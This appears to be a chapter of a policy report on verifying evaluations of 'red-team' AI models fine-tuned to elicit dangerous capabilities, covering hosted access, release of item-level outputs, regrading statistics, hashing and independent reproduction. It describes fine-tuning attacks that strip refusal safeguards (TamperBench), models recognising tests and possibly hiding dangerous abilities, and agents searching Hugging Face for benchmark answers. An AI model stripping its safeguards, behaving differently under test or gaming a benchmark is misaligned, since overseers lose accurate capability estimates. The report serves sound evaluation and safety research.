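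Split deployment puts some of a model's layers on the user's machine and keeps the others on a server. The two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden layers if there are only a few, and researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty grows as the developer hides more. With a red-team model, an attacker could also try replacing the hidden layers with the matching ones from the public base model. The resulting model might perform worse, but it could keep some of the dangerous capabilities.

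Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so a copied file won't run elsewhere. Casper and colleagues think the specialised equipment may be too expensive for poorer developers and that the method would be useful only in niche cases.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt prompts for it, so every user would still need the developer's cooperation. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

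### Paying for the service

OpenAI and Anthropic can recover the cost of vetted access from customers. A university or charity that has made a red-team model also needs computers, security and someone to read the logs, but has hardly any customers to pay for them.

The computing for a single study can be cheap. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each, with eight answers of 2,000 tokens to each question. At Mythos 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it would cost about $840, which most research grants could cover. But Anthropic spreads the cost of its machines and staff over a great many users, and a red-team project might have only ten users to share such costs.

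The cost of hosting a model also depends on its size. An H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory cost about $25,000 in early 2025. A university could host a model like gpt-oss-120b on one such chip, though it would also have to pay for the rest of the server. A model as large as Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, would need at least 18 chips, which would cost about $450,000.

If the project charges its users the full cost, it will exclude poorer researchers. The developer of the base model could pay, but it could stop if the researchers' findings embarrassed it. Companies' free credits usually apply only to their own services. A government institute might offer its machines, but foreign researchers might not be willing to use them. The most dependable source of money is probably whoever funded the red-team model, provided that its makers include hosting in the original budget.

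The makers can also save money by opening the service only at set times. If they rented 18 chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, a full year would cost about $315,000, while four two-week sessions would cost about $48,000. Staff could read the logs closely during those weeks and do other work in between. But a researcher who found something surprising on the last day of a session would have to wait nearly three months to follow it up.

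## Publishing the raw evaluation outputs

The raw outputs of a test already exist when the makers write up their results, and storing them costs very little, whereas hosted access needs chips, security and staff for as long as it lasts. Raw outputs are enough to check the grading, but those of a red-team model may include correct answers to dangerous questions.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) proposed that researchers release every system's result on every test item, because averages can hide failures. Their example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also cited an analysis in which just 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Researchers had little incentive to do the extra work,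 and many feared that others would find flaws in their systems or beat them to the next paper. Burnell and colleagues accepted that some results have to stay private, but thought most could be released.

### A complete record of one item

A useful record covers more than the question and the answer:

| Field | Contents | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The original question and the exact text that the model received | Judge whether the question measures real danger |
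| Model version | A fingerprint of the weights, and the machine and software that ran them | Confirm that two results come from the same model |
| Settings | Randomness, length limit, number of attempts | Spot answers that a limit cut short |
| Tools | Every search, command and result | See whether the model looked up the answer |
| Full response | All the text, including reasoning, refusals and blank replies | Grade the answer again |
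| Grader | The person or AI model that marked it, with the instructions | Find out why a grade is wrong |
| Grade | The score, and any later correction | Recompute the totals |

Test results often lack some of these details. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results on more than 22,000 models in 31 formats. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of entries gave the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and 27% named the service or software that ran the model. Such details can greatly affect scores. Different testing software produced reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge exam.

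Batzner and colleagues designed a shared format to fix this. Each test run gets a summary file, and an optional second file holds the prompts, responses, scores and the full sequence of any tool calls. Programs automatically convert logs from three common testing tools into the format. Nobody can overwrite a record once the repository accepts it, and contributors correct errors through a separate, visible procedure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents a similar collection, OpenEval, with over 10.7 million responses from 444 models. If a red-team project used one of these formats, others could compare its model with existing ones much more easily.

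### Regrading the answers

Suppose a team sends 200 dangerous prompts to its red-team model, and an AI grader marks 120 of the answers as harmful. The published rate is 60%. The team releases the outputs, and outside experts read the 120 answers. They decide that 40 of them are useless, because the model sounded confident but its instructions wouldn't work. That leaves 80 harmful answers out of 200, or 40%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

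margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The corrected rate is therefore 40%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. The margin covers only chance variation in the team's choice of prompts, so it excludes any mistakes by the experts.

The experts should also read the 80 answers that the grader passed as harmless. If 10 of those are useful to an attacker, the rate goes back up to 45%. Checking only the answers graded harmful can lower the rate but never raise it, so a developer that wants to release a model might be happy to skip the rest.

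Outsiders who can see the prompts can also check the margin itself. The formula assumes 200 separate questions, but the team may have written 20 questions and reworded each one ten times. For groups of m similar prompts, whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of prompts is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 prompts are worth about 36, and the margin grows from 7 points to 16.

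Item-level results can also make a comparison more precise, which helps in estimating marginal risk. Suppose the red-team model gives 80 harmful answers and a public rival gives 70 on the same 200 prompts. From the totals alone, the difference is 5 points with a margin of error of about 9.5, so it could easily be chance. The item-level records might show that the models differ on only 14 prompts, with the red-team model giving the harmful answer on 12 and the rival on 2. The margin of error then shrinks to about 3.6 points, so the difference looks real.

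In December 2025, regrading raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's team had reported a poor score for the model before the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them about better results with different software and several grading errors. The team checked the responses by hand, marked eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth, which nobody could solve because its data was no longer online. The score with the new software rose from 78% to 95%.

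The team had written its grading rules when the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks. Opus 4.5 often used a valid method that the rules didn't anticipate, and the automatic grader failed it. The same could happen to a red-team model with unusual skills, and its makers would then report that it was less dangerous than it was.

### The Anzen audit of Kimi K3

An outside audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how useful logs can be and how easily some go missing. Agarwal (2026) tested the model for the research group Anzen Research two weeks after Moonshot released the weights. He tested K3 as released, not a red-team version. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* links to a public collection of logs and to the code that draws his charts from them.

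He ran K3 both through Moonshot's own service and on another company's machines using the published weights. K3 seemed to refuse 70% of a set of harmless prompts on Moonshot's service, compared with 4% when run from the published weights. In the logs, most of the harmless prompts sent to Moonshot's service had empty replies. Moonshot's filter had blocked them, and the test had counted the blanks as refusals by the model, which accounts for most of the gap.

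A similar problem affected one of the models Agarwal used for comparison. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, about what guessing would score. But a filter had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and Sonnet answered 65.1% of the rest correctly. As with refusals, neither figure reliably measures the model's biology knowledge. Sonnet's item-by-item logs are public, so anyone can redo this calculation.

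Agarwal also checked his AI graders by reading 100 transcripts without seeing their verdicts. He judged that K3 had stated that it was being tested in every transcript. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93 of them and Sonnet on 73. He attributes the misses to the graders seeing only the first 6,000 characters of long transcripts. He was the only human reader, so it would be useful for a second person to read the transcripts.

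Agarwal writes that all his logs are public, but he acknowledges that K3's item-level logs are missing for two tests, the biology exam and a cybersecurity exam. Readers have only the totals for these, and the biology totals don't quite match. In his results K3 scores 88.9% on the 1,273 biology questions, while his list of runs has 89.1% on 6,365, exactly five times as many, perhaps because he ran the exam five times. The difference is trivial, but outsiders can't explain it without the logs.

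OpenAI revoked an evaluator's API key for "prohibitive biological use" after he had used its models to take and grade biology tests. He found no sign that the revocation had affected any results. Still, people who regrade a red-team model's answers with a commercial AI model could lose their accounts, so they may need a grader that runs on their own machines.

### Faulty questions and copied answers

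Answers from many models can expose bad test questions. Models that do well on the rest of an exam should usually get a good question right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* includes this check for 66 models on 567 questions from a well-known general-knowledge exam. On one good question, the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the rest was 0.84. On some others, the correlation was close to zero or negative, which can mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

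Looking at the answers can also reveal that a test measures the wrong skill. The same paper examines 1,000 short logic puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The questions fell into three clusters that matched the correct answers almost perfectly. In one cluster, the answer was always "sheep". Some models apparently did well because they tended to name a particular animal, whether or not they had followed the logic.

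A red-team project usually has only a few versions of one model, too few for this kind of analysis, so it would have to combine its records with other teams' results on the same questions. If the questions are secret, experts can read them instead, which is slower but may catch faults that statistics would miss.

Records of tool use show whether a model earned its score. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) 21,730 times on nine tests, at a cost of about $40,000. They shared all the logs and used AI to help read those from four of the tests. The logs revealed two problems that the final scores did not show. Some agents had searched Hugging Face for the test's answers instead of doing the task, and the software around one agent had a data leak, so the researchers threw out that agent's results.

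### Questions that outputs can't settle

Even perfect records won't show whether the team drew out the model's full ability. Before the CORE-Bench grades were corrected, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The logs from the 42% run were genuine, and an expert could have confirmed nearly every grade, but they understated what the model could do. A reader may notice signs of weak elicitation, such as answers cut off halfway or tools that kept crashing, but someone has to run the model again to find out how much better it could have done.

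The outputs also cover only the prompts the team used. A red-team model that fails 200 questions about one group of pathogens might do well on questions about another group, or on the same questions in another language.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do recognise tests more often, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. Transcripts help if the model writes that it suspects a test, as K3 did, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

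Finally, outsiders can't easily tell whether the published set is complete. A team could run a test five times and release only the mildest run, or drop the 30 most alarming answers. It could also lose files by accident. Gaps in the numbering might reveal that something is missing, but a team hiding results could renumber the rest.

### The danger in the answers

The main danger comes from long written answers. If a biology version correctly explains how to fix a failed step in growing a pathogen, anyone who reads the explanation can use it without a powerful computer or skill in writing prompts.

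Outside checkers want to see expert grades, but publishing them with the model's answers could be more dangerous than publishing the answers alone. Models mix good advice with confident mistakes, and a novice attacker often can't tell which is which. With the grades, the attacker could pick out the answers marked "correct and complete".

A large set of outputs could also help train another model. A test of 1,000 questions with eight answers each produces 8,000 answers, and someone could train a public model on only the highest-graded ones. A host's limits on each user would not prevent this, because the answers would already be public.

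As with weights, publishing a model's answers adds the most risk when they show a new dangerous skill. A helpful-only model's answers add little risk unless experts have graded them.

Agents' logs can also expose secrets by accident. *Soei* (2026), a study of records from AI coding agents, found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of 45 sessions. The agents had repeated these strings in their own messages and put them into commands. A team that tests a cyber model on its own network should expect similar strings in its logs.

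### Redaction, samples and partial release

One way to make raw outputs safer to publish is to remove the dangerous parts. Before releasing the test data for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which covers failures in groups of AI agents, researchers automatically filtered out file paths and possible personal details, then inspected every record by hand. This approach works well for names and passwords because they follow familiar patterns, but finding the dangerous sentence in a page of biology takes an expert. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing 8,000 answers would take over 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work.

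Redacting the key steps of a dangerous answer also prevents outside experts from judging whether those steps would work. The redactions may even help an attacker by showing which steps the developers thought were important. Withholding the whole answer is usually safer than cutting a few words from it.

The makers could publish only a few examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that public reports on biological tests include one example question from each set, redacted where necessary. It also recommends sharing in-depth methods and detailed analysis only within trusted networks, and keeping private data sets private. An example helps readers understand the test, but it provides almost no evidence about the grading because the makers chose it.

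A random sample is better evidence. If experts check 20 randomly chosen grades and agree with them all, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the grades are wrong. With 60 grades, the limit falls to about 5%. Checking a random sample could be a good compromise, as long as someone other than the makers picks the sample and approved experts read the most dangerous answers in private.

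Releasing only the harmless items is safer still, takes little work, and lets readers check the testing software, the settings and the general quality of the grading. But the grader may do well on ordinary biology and badly on pathogens, where correct answers are harder to recognise.

The best first step for a dangerous model is probably to publish a table of results without the text of the prompts and answers. For each item, the table would give a code number, the broad subject, the settings, whether the model refused, the grade and the kind of grader. Outsiders could then recompute every total and margin of error, separate refusals from wrong answers and compare models prompt by prompt. They couldn't regrade the answers, but the table would be nearly useless to an attacker.

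### Encryption, marker strings and hashes

Public logs can spoil a test for later models. Developers may collect the questions and answers as training data without noticing. Models that can search the web may also find them during the test, which Scale Labs calls search-time contamination. CORE-Bench kept a second set of papers private for use once systems got good at the first.

Kapoor and colleagues encrypt their logs to keep out automated scrapers. Their agent-evals collection on Hugging Face includes encrypted results from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. They also publish a decryption script, so anyone who runs it can read the logs. This protects the test, but it wouldn't keep dangerous answers from a determined person. To do that, the makers would have to give the key only to people they had vetted. Those people could leak the logs as easily as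 they could leak weights, but no one could use leaked logs to get answers to new questions.

A marker string is a unique random code that a test's creators put in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any file that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on the files. The method takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies a question to another site without the code.

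The makers can publish a cryptographic hash of their full records on the day they announce their results and keep the records private. A hash is a kind of fingerprint, like the one a host could publish for its weights file. Changing even one comma in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. If an auditor or a court gets access to the records two years later, it can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them since.

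When a record is just a letter and a grade, an outsider could guess its contents by hashing every possibility, so the makers should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. They should hash each record separately and then hash the list of hashes, so that they can later reveal one answer and prove it was in the original set without revealing the others.

A record designed to expose tampering needs little storage or computing time. The *Soei* study stored five months of one developer's agent activity, 42,398 events, in a 15-megabyte record of this kind, and checking all of it took a third of a second on a laptop. The software removed passwords before storing anything. This is the right order because deleting them afterwards would change the hash.

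A hash can't prove that the records were genuine or complete when the makers calculated it. The makers can reduce this doubt by publishing a hash of the prompts and the planned number of runs before testing starts. A dishonest team could still practise in secret and announce only the test it expected to pass.

Hashes also make random checks more convincing. The makers could publish the hash of their 200 answers and announce that they will use next week's public lottery numbers to choose 20 for an outside expert to read. They couldn't know in advance which answers to alter, and the other 180 would stay private. The makers would still need an expert whom both they and their critics trust.

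## Having an independent team reproduce the result

Raw outputs and hashes let outsiders check a test that has already been run. Someone else has to repeat some of the work to find out whether a second test would give the same score, or whether the developers could have elicited more capability from the model. "Independently checked" can mean anything from a few meetings to a complete rebuild of the red-team model, so it helps to distinguish four checks.

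| Check | What outsiders do | What they need | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method review | Read the plan and question the researchers | Documents and meetings | The plan was sensible | Whether the makers carried it out well and reported it correctly |
| Outside test | Put their own questions to the original red-team model | Hosted access or the weights | The finding doesn't depend on the makers' choice of questions or their grading | Whether the makers trained the model hard enough |
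| Rerun | Repeat the makers' whole evaluation, with the same questions, settings and comparison models | The model, the questions and the testing software | The published scores weren't a slip or a lucky run | Faults in the questions themselves; weak training |
| Rebuild | Train their own red-team version from the public base model, then test it | Data, expertise and computing | Another team can reach the same ability | Whether a better team could reach more |

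The checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger check doesn't include the weaker ones. For example, a team that reran OpenAI's gpt-oss evaluation with the faulty early version of ProtocolQA would have got similarly inflated scores and declared them confirmed. METR's reviewers, who only read documents and met OpenAI's researchers, had asked for extra checks on that test.

A rebuild can also tell us more when it produces a strong model than when it produces a weak one. If the makers report a weak model and a second team gets a much stronger one from the same base, the reassuring result was wrong. If the second model is just as weak, both teams may have fallen short of what an attacker could do. When the original result was alarming, a second strong model confirms that a dangerous model can be built, but a weak one may only mean that the second team was less skilled.

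### METR's review of the gpt-oss method

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had outside experts review its plan for training the red-team versions. One reviewer, METR, has published an account of its part. OpenAI sent METR an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model given the same kind of training, so METR was judging the method from a trial on a different model.

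OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could suggest. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The company did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea, or what attackers richer than the one in its paper might do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. The review didn't cover this case, which could happen without anyone meaning harm.

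METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, by METR's account |
|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed the test and reran all the models |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing during the test, in biology and cybersecurity | Published this for one test |
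| State the attacker's computing, skill and data | Did so in the paper |
| Separate refusals from inability, before and after training | Published results for the helpful-only version and described how it was trained |
| Say what would count as High, and why | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

OpenAI's model card lists nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's own tally is eight, perhaps because METR treats the last urgent item as only partly addressed. METR was fairly generous with the others. For example, it counts the request about computing during the test as implemented, although it had asked for results in two fields and reports that OpenAI provided them for a single test.

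ProtocolQA got so much attention because o3, which OpenAI considered close to the High threshold in biology, already beat the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. A model that also beat them on ProtocolQA might well have reached the threshold. METR couldn't confirm this because OpenAI never showed it what the threshold was. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Failing that, it suggests they share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before an evaluation begins.

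METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference, in a passage about the thresholds, to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed on the point METR couldn't verify, but not how.

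The review seems to have improved the study, especially the training data and the reporting of refusals, but it did not test the result. METR's account describes no experiments by METR on the red-team versions, and METR judged whether OpenAI had followed its advice mainly by reading the finished paper. The machine-learning conference ICLR later accepted the study by Wallace and colleagues, but conference referees usually see only the paper.

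### When other teams attack a safeguard

The best evidence that outside checks change conclusions comes from research on tamper-resistant safeguards. Their designers claim these safeguards resist thousands of hostile training examples or more. But Casper and colleagues report that they lasted several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them, and that longer-lasting safeguards tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

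The gap between the two figures is hard to measure because one counts training steps and the other counts examples. A training step usually processes a batch of examples. If each batch held 16, an attack of 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, and a designer who claimed "thousands" would have been right.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *TamperBench*. They built a common set of tests because designers of safeguards had each been choosing their own attacks and measures. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the tampering was hostile, and some was ordinary retraining on harmless data that might weaken the safeguards by accident. (When they cite the finding by Casper and colleagues, they give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording does.)

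An attack may fail with some settings and succeed with others, so the researchers ran an automated search of 40 trials for each attack. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. From each search they reported the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its original score on a general knowledge exam. Without that limit, the search could pick a model too damaged to be useful. One version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its exam score had dropped from 59% to 18%, so its advice might have been worthless.

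The researchers could make all 21 models score above 0.74 within the limit. Five of these were versions of a Llama model with added defences, and for them the researchers used the weights published by the defences' designers, which corresponds to an outside test. They then programmed seven defences themselves and applied each to three public models, which is closer to a rebuild. None of these 21 new models resisted all the attacks while keeping its general ability.

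The two approaches complement each other. If the researchers had tested only their own versions, a designer could have blamed the failure on bad programming. If they had tested only the published weights, nobody would know whether the defence might work on another model. Two defences went through both checks, with broadly similar results:

- CRL made no difference to the average harmfulness after hostile attacks when the researchers used its designers' weights (0.85 with or without it). In the researchers' own version, the average stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both models that had been trained to follow instructions.
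- TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 in its designers' weights. But the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge exam before anyone attacked it, against about 0.45 for the undefended one, partly because it ignored the required answer format. In the researchers' own version, TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The designers' original claims may have been correct. Several of the defences were meant for a weaker attacker, so the researchers also tried a much milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. When they tuned one defence against this attack, one model's harmfulness score after it was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Neither of the two defences they tuned this way helped much against the full-strength attack. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which attacker to plan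 for, and a second team can't settle that by repeating the experiment.

Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse, so their findings don't apply to models that never learned a subject because the developer filtered it out of the training data. Their experiments with larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, were preliminary but gave similar results. Stephen Casper co-wrote both of the main sources here, so they aren't independent of each other. But he also helped design one of the five defences that failed, which makes it harder to suspect him of wanting that result.

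### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, carried out an outside evaluation of Kimi K3, a public model. Nobody had made a red-team version of it first. The evaluation gives a good idea of how much an official body is willing to publish and how much of that another team could repeat.

The institutes used two tests. One, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

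The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through it. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the route. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the route in one of its ten attempts.

The published assessment includes these totals, the number of tasks and attempts, the limit on how much text the model could process, and a chart of the milestones each model reached. It contains no transcripts, and it refers readers to earlier reports for the method of combining scores into an overall rating. The institutes say they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, so K3's overall rating comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. They updated the assessment on August 12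 without listing the changes.

Another team could repeat the ExploitBench part for K3, because the test is public and, as TechInformed reports, the custom licence on K3's weights lets others run the model. Using those weights would be worthwhile, since Agarwal's audit found that K3 behaved quite differently through Moonshot's own service. The comparison with American models is much harder to repeat, because the institutes tested those models with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public only gets the versions with safeguards on.

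Two governments took part, but this was one evaluation. If each institute had run the tests separately and compared results only at the end, agreement would have been evidence that neither had made a serious mistake. Pooling the work gave them one set of results sooner, and probably more cheaply, but a fault in the shared set-up would affect all the results.

### How close two results have to be

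Repeating K3's test could easily mislead, because K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second team that also made ten attempts would see no successes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). That team might then report that it couldn't reproduce the finding, even though both teams had tested the same model in the same way.

Larger tests have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the makers of a red-team model report that it answered 62% of 200 questions correctly, and a second team gets 55% on 200 questions of its own. The 95% margin of error for the difference is:

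margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.10

The scores differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of 10, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in the second team's favour to 17 points in the makers' favour. The repeat neither confirms nor refutes the first result. The margin would fall to just under 7 points with 400 questions each, and to about 3 with 2,000 each.

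The second team found no significant difference here, but that doesn't show that the two results agree, because a small, sloppy repeat will rarely find a significant difference even when a real one exists. To show agreement, the teams should decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, say 5 points, and then check that the whole range of plausible differences falls within that limit. With 800 questions each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.8 points, so their scores would have to be almost identical to meet that standard.

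If both teams use the same 200 questions, comparing their item-by-item records also narrows the margin of error here. For example, the runs might differ on only 30 questions, with the makers' run right on 22 and the second team's right on 8. The margin would then shrink to about 5 points, less than the 7-point gap between the scores, so something other than chance probably separates the two runs. The teams would then need to find out whether the settings, the grader or the model caused the difference.

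A rebuild adds variation that more questions can't remove. Training involves random choices, so two models made with the same recipe will differ somewhat. If scores typically vary by 3 points from one training run to the next (an invented figure), the margin in the example rises from 10 points to 13, and it would stay above 8 even with unlimited questions. Only more rebuilds could reduce it further, and if the skill being tested is dangerous, each rebuild creates another dangerous model.

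The computing budget usually limits the other checks. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise. A second team could use a tool like this to spend less of its budget on questions that every version gets right.

### The "type H" botulinum toxin

Biologists had a similar dispute after 2013, when a laboratory at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Scientists already knew of seven types, A to G, the last found in 1970. Its researchers discovered the new one in bacteria from a baby with botulism, called it type H, and reported that existing antitoxins didn't stop it.

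The researchers consulted several government agencies and decided to keep the toxin's genetic sequence secret. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but it made an exception on the grounds that nobody yet had an antitoxin. According to GBH (2014), other botulism researchers soon complained that the California laboratory was withholding the bacteria as well as the sequence, so no one could confirm the claim or start work on protecting the public.

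The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received the bacteria after what GBH describes as a two-year wait. Its scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin in mice and in cultured nerve cells. Antitoxins against types A and B together blocked everything the bacteria produced, and the government's emergency stockpile already contained both. The new toxin was a hybrid with parts resembling types A and F, and the type A antitoxin worked on it.

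Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that the two groups had used different antitoxins. The California group had an older military product, and she guessed that it was weaker. If she is right, that group may have reported its experiment accurately and still drawn the wrong conclusion. A review of the paper would probably have missed this, but the CDC's tests with a different antitoxin revealed it.

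The original alarm was exaggerated, but the most reassuring accounts of the retest slightly understated the danger. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), who include two of the original discoverers, later agreed in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that type A antitoxin neutralises the toxin. But they reported that this takes far more antitoxin than neutralising ordinary type A toxin does, and that one vial might not be enough for some patients. They also found that part of the toxin differs from all seven known types, and proposed calling the toxin HA.

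Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, use the case to argue that too much caution with dangerous information can make the danger harder to assess. By restricting the toxin and its sequence, the discoverers also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. The health department defended its decision in a statement to NPR, saying that such discoveries were unusual for it and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

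In a commentary that CIDRAP reported, the geneticist Paul Keim, a former chair of the US biosecurity advisory board, said the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence. He also approved of sending the bacteria to government-vetted laboratories, but thought this should have happened sooner, perhaps even before publication. He thought the discoverers could also have shared the sequence confidentially under a signed agreement. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. To keep rivals from abusing such secrecy, he suggested that a neutral third party hold the data or that the agreement set a date for releasing it.

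A red-team model's weights are the equivalent of the bacteria. An outside test on the original specimen resolved the main question about type H, and it needed neither publication nor a rebuild. But biologists had the advantage that US law already regulated which laboratories could hold dangerous bacteria and how they could transfer them. The makers of a red-team model would have to arrange equivalent controls themselves.

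### The cost of a second dangerous model

A rebuild creates a new copy of the weights, whereas an outside test or a rerun can use the makers' own copy if they host it. In the earlier example, where each holder had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, one rebuild raises the yearly risk to about 2%, and three raise it to nearly 4%. The second team may also keep half-finished versions from its training, which are easy to forget and may be almost as capable.

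This matters very little for helpful-only models. Hossain and colleagues' main experiment covered 189 pairs of model and attack with 40 trials each, or more than 7,500 attempts to break small public models. Anyone can already download models like the ones they produced. This becomes a problem when a red-team model has new dangerous skills, which is also when the claim most needs checking.

Reproduction also spreads knowledge of the method, because the second team has to learn how the first did it. If both teams publish descriptions, each may fill gaps in the other. Lewis and colleagues point out that the part of a dangerous project that is hardest to discover is also the most hazardous to reveal. Two teams that have compared notes will know which part that was, and they should agree before they start that neither will publish it. Even if the teams announce only that the reproduction worked,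 attackers learn that someone other than the original makers can do it.

A university group would also struggle to match the seven-figure computing budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker, or the company's own training software and private biology data. It would have to start from a slightly different model, because Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss and outsiders have only the released version. If the university's model came out weaker than OpenAI's, the most likely explanation would be a shortage of money and data, and we would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's claim.

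Two checks are cheaper than a full reproduction and provide part of the same evidence. An outside team could continue training the model on the makers' machines, which would test whether the makers stopped too early without giving anyone else a copy of the weights. The team could also use the same method to train a model in a harmless field that needs similar skills, such as finding mistakes in brewing protocols. Success would show that the method works as described, but not that the makers tried as hard in the dangerous field. The resulting model would be safe to publish.

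### Who counts as independent

A team with a million dollars' worth of computing and expertise in training large models probably works for an AI company, used to work for one, or depends on one for access. Rivals can do a rebuild and have a strong motive to look for faults, but a company that sells closed models would also benefit from making a free competitor look dangerous. Governments have interests too. The American institute that compared Kimi K3 with US models belongs to a government that wants its industry to stay ahead, and working with the British reduces that concern only a little.

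Every team has some interests, and readers need to know what they are. The most useful facts are who chose the team, who paid it, what it was forbidden to examine and whether anyone could block publication. METR disclosed the last two in its gpt-oss account, including the removed reference, which makes the account more credible than if it had omitted them.

An independent team can also make the same mistake as the original team if both use the same public questions, AI grader and base model. If the budget allows only one outside check, the outside team should probably rerun a small part of the original evaluation to make sure that its set-up matches, and spend the rest of the budget on its own questions and graders.

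## Releasing in stages

The makers of a red-team model can release it in stages, deciding before each step whether to take it. They can publish a summary, show the raw outputs to reviewers a few months later, and then open hosted access. Casper and colleagues say of open-weight models in general that a developer who starts with partial access can watch for unexpected uses and still change its safeguards or plans.

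### Stages and mere delays

A developer can widen access in steps, for example by admitting security partners first, then paying customers, then everyone else. It can also release the material in steps, starting with scores, then transcripts, then weights. The developer can vary how long each step lasts.

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers used those months to study whether readers believed the model's text and whether software could detect it. But OpenAI hadn't said in advance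 how much misuse would make it stop. And in August, two other researchers published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model.

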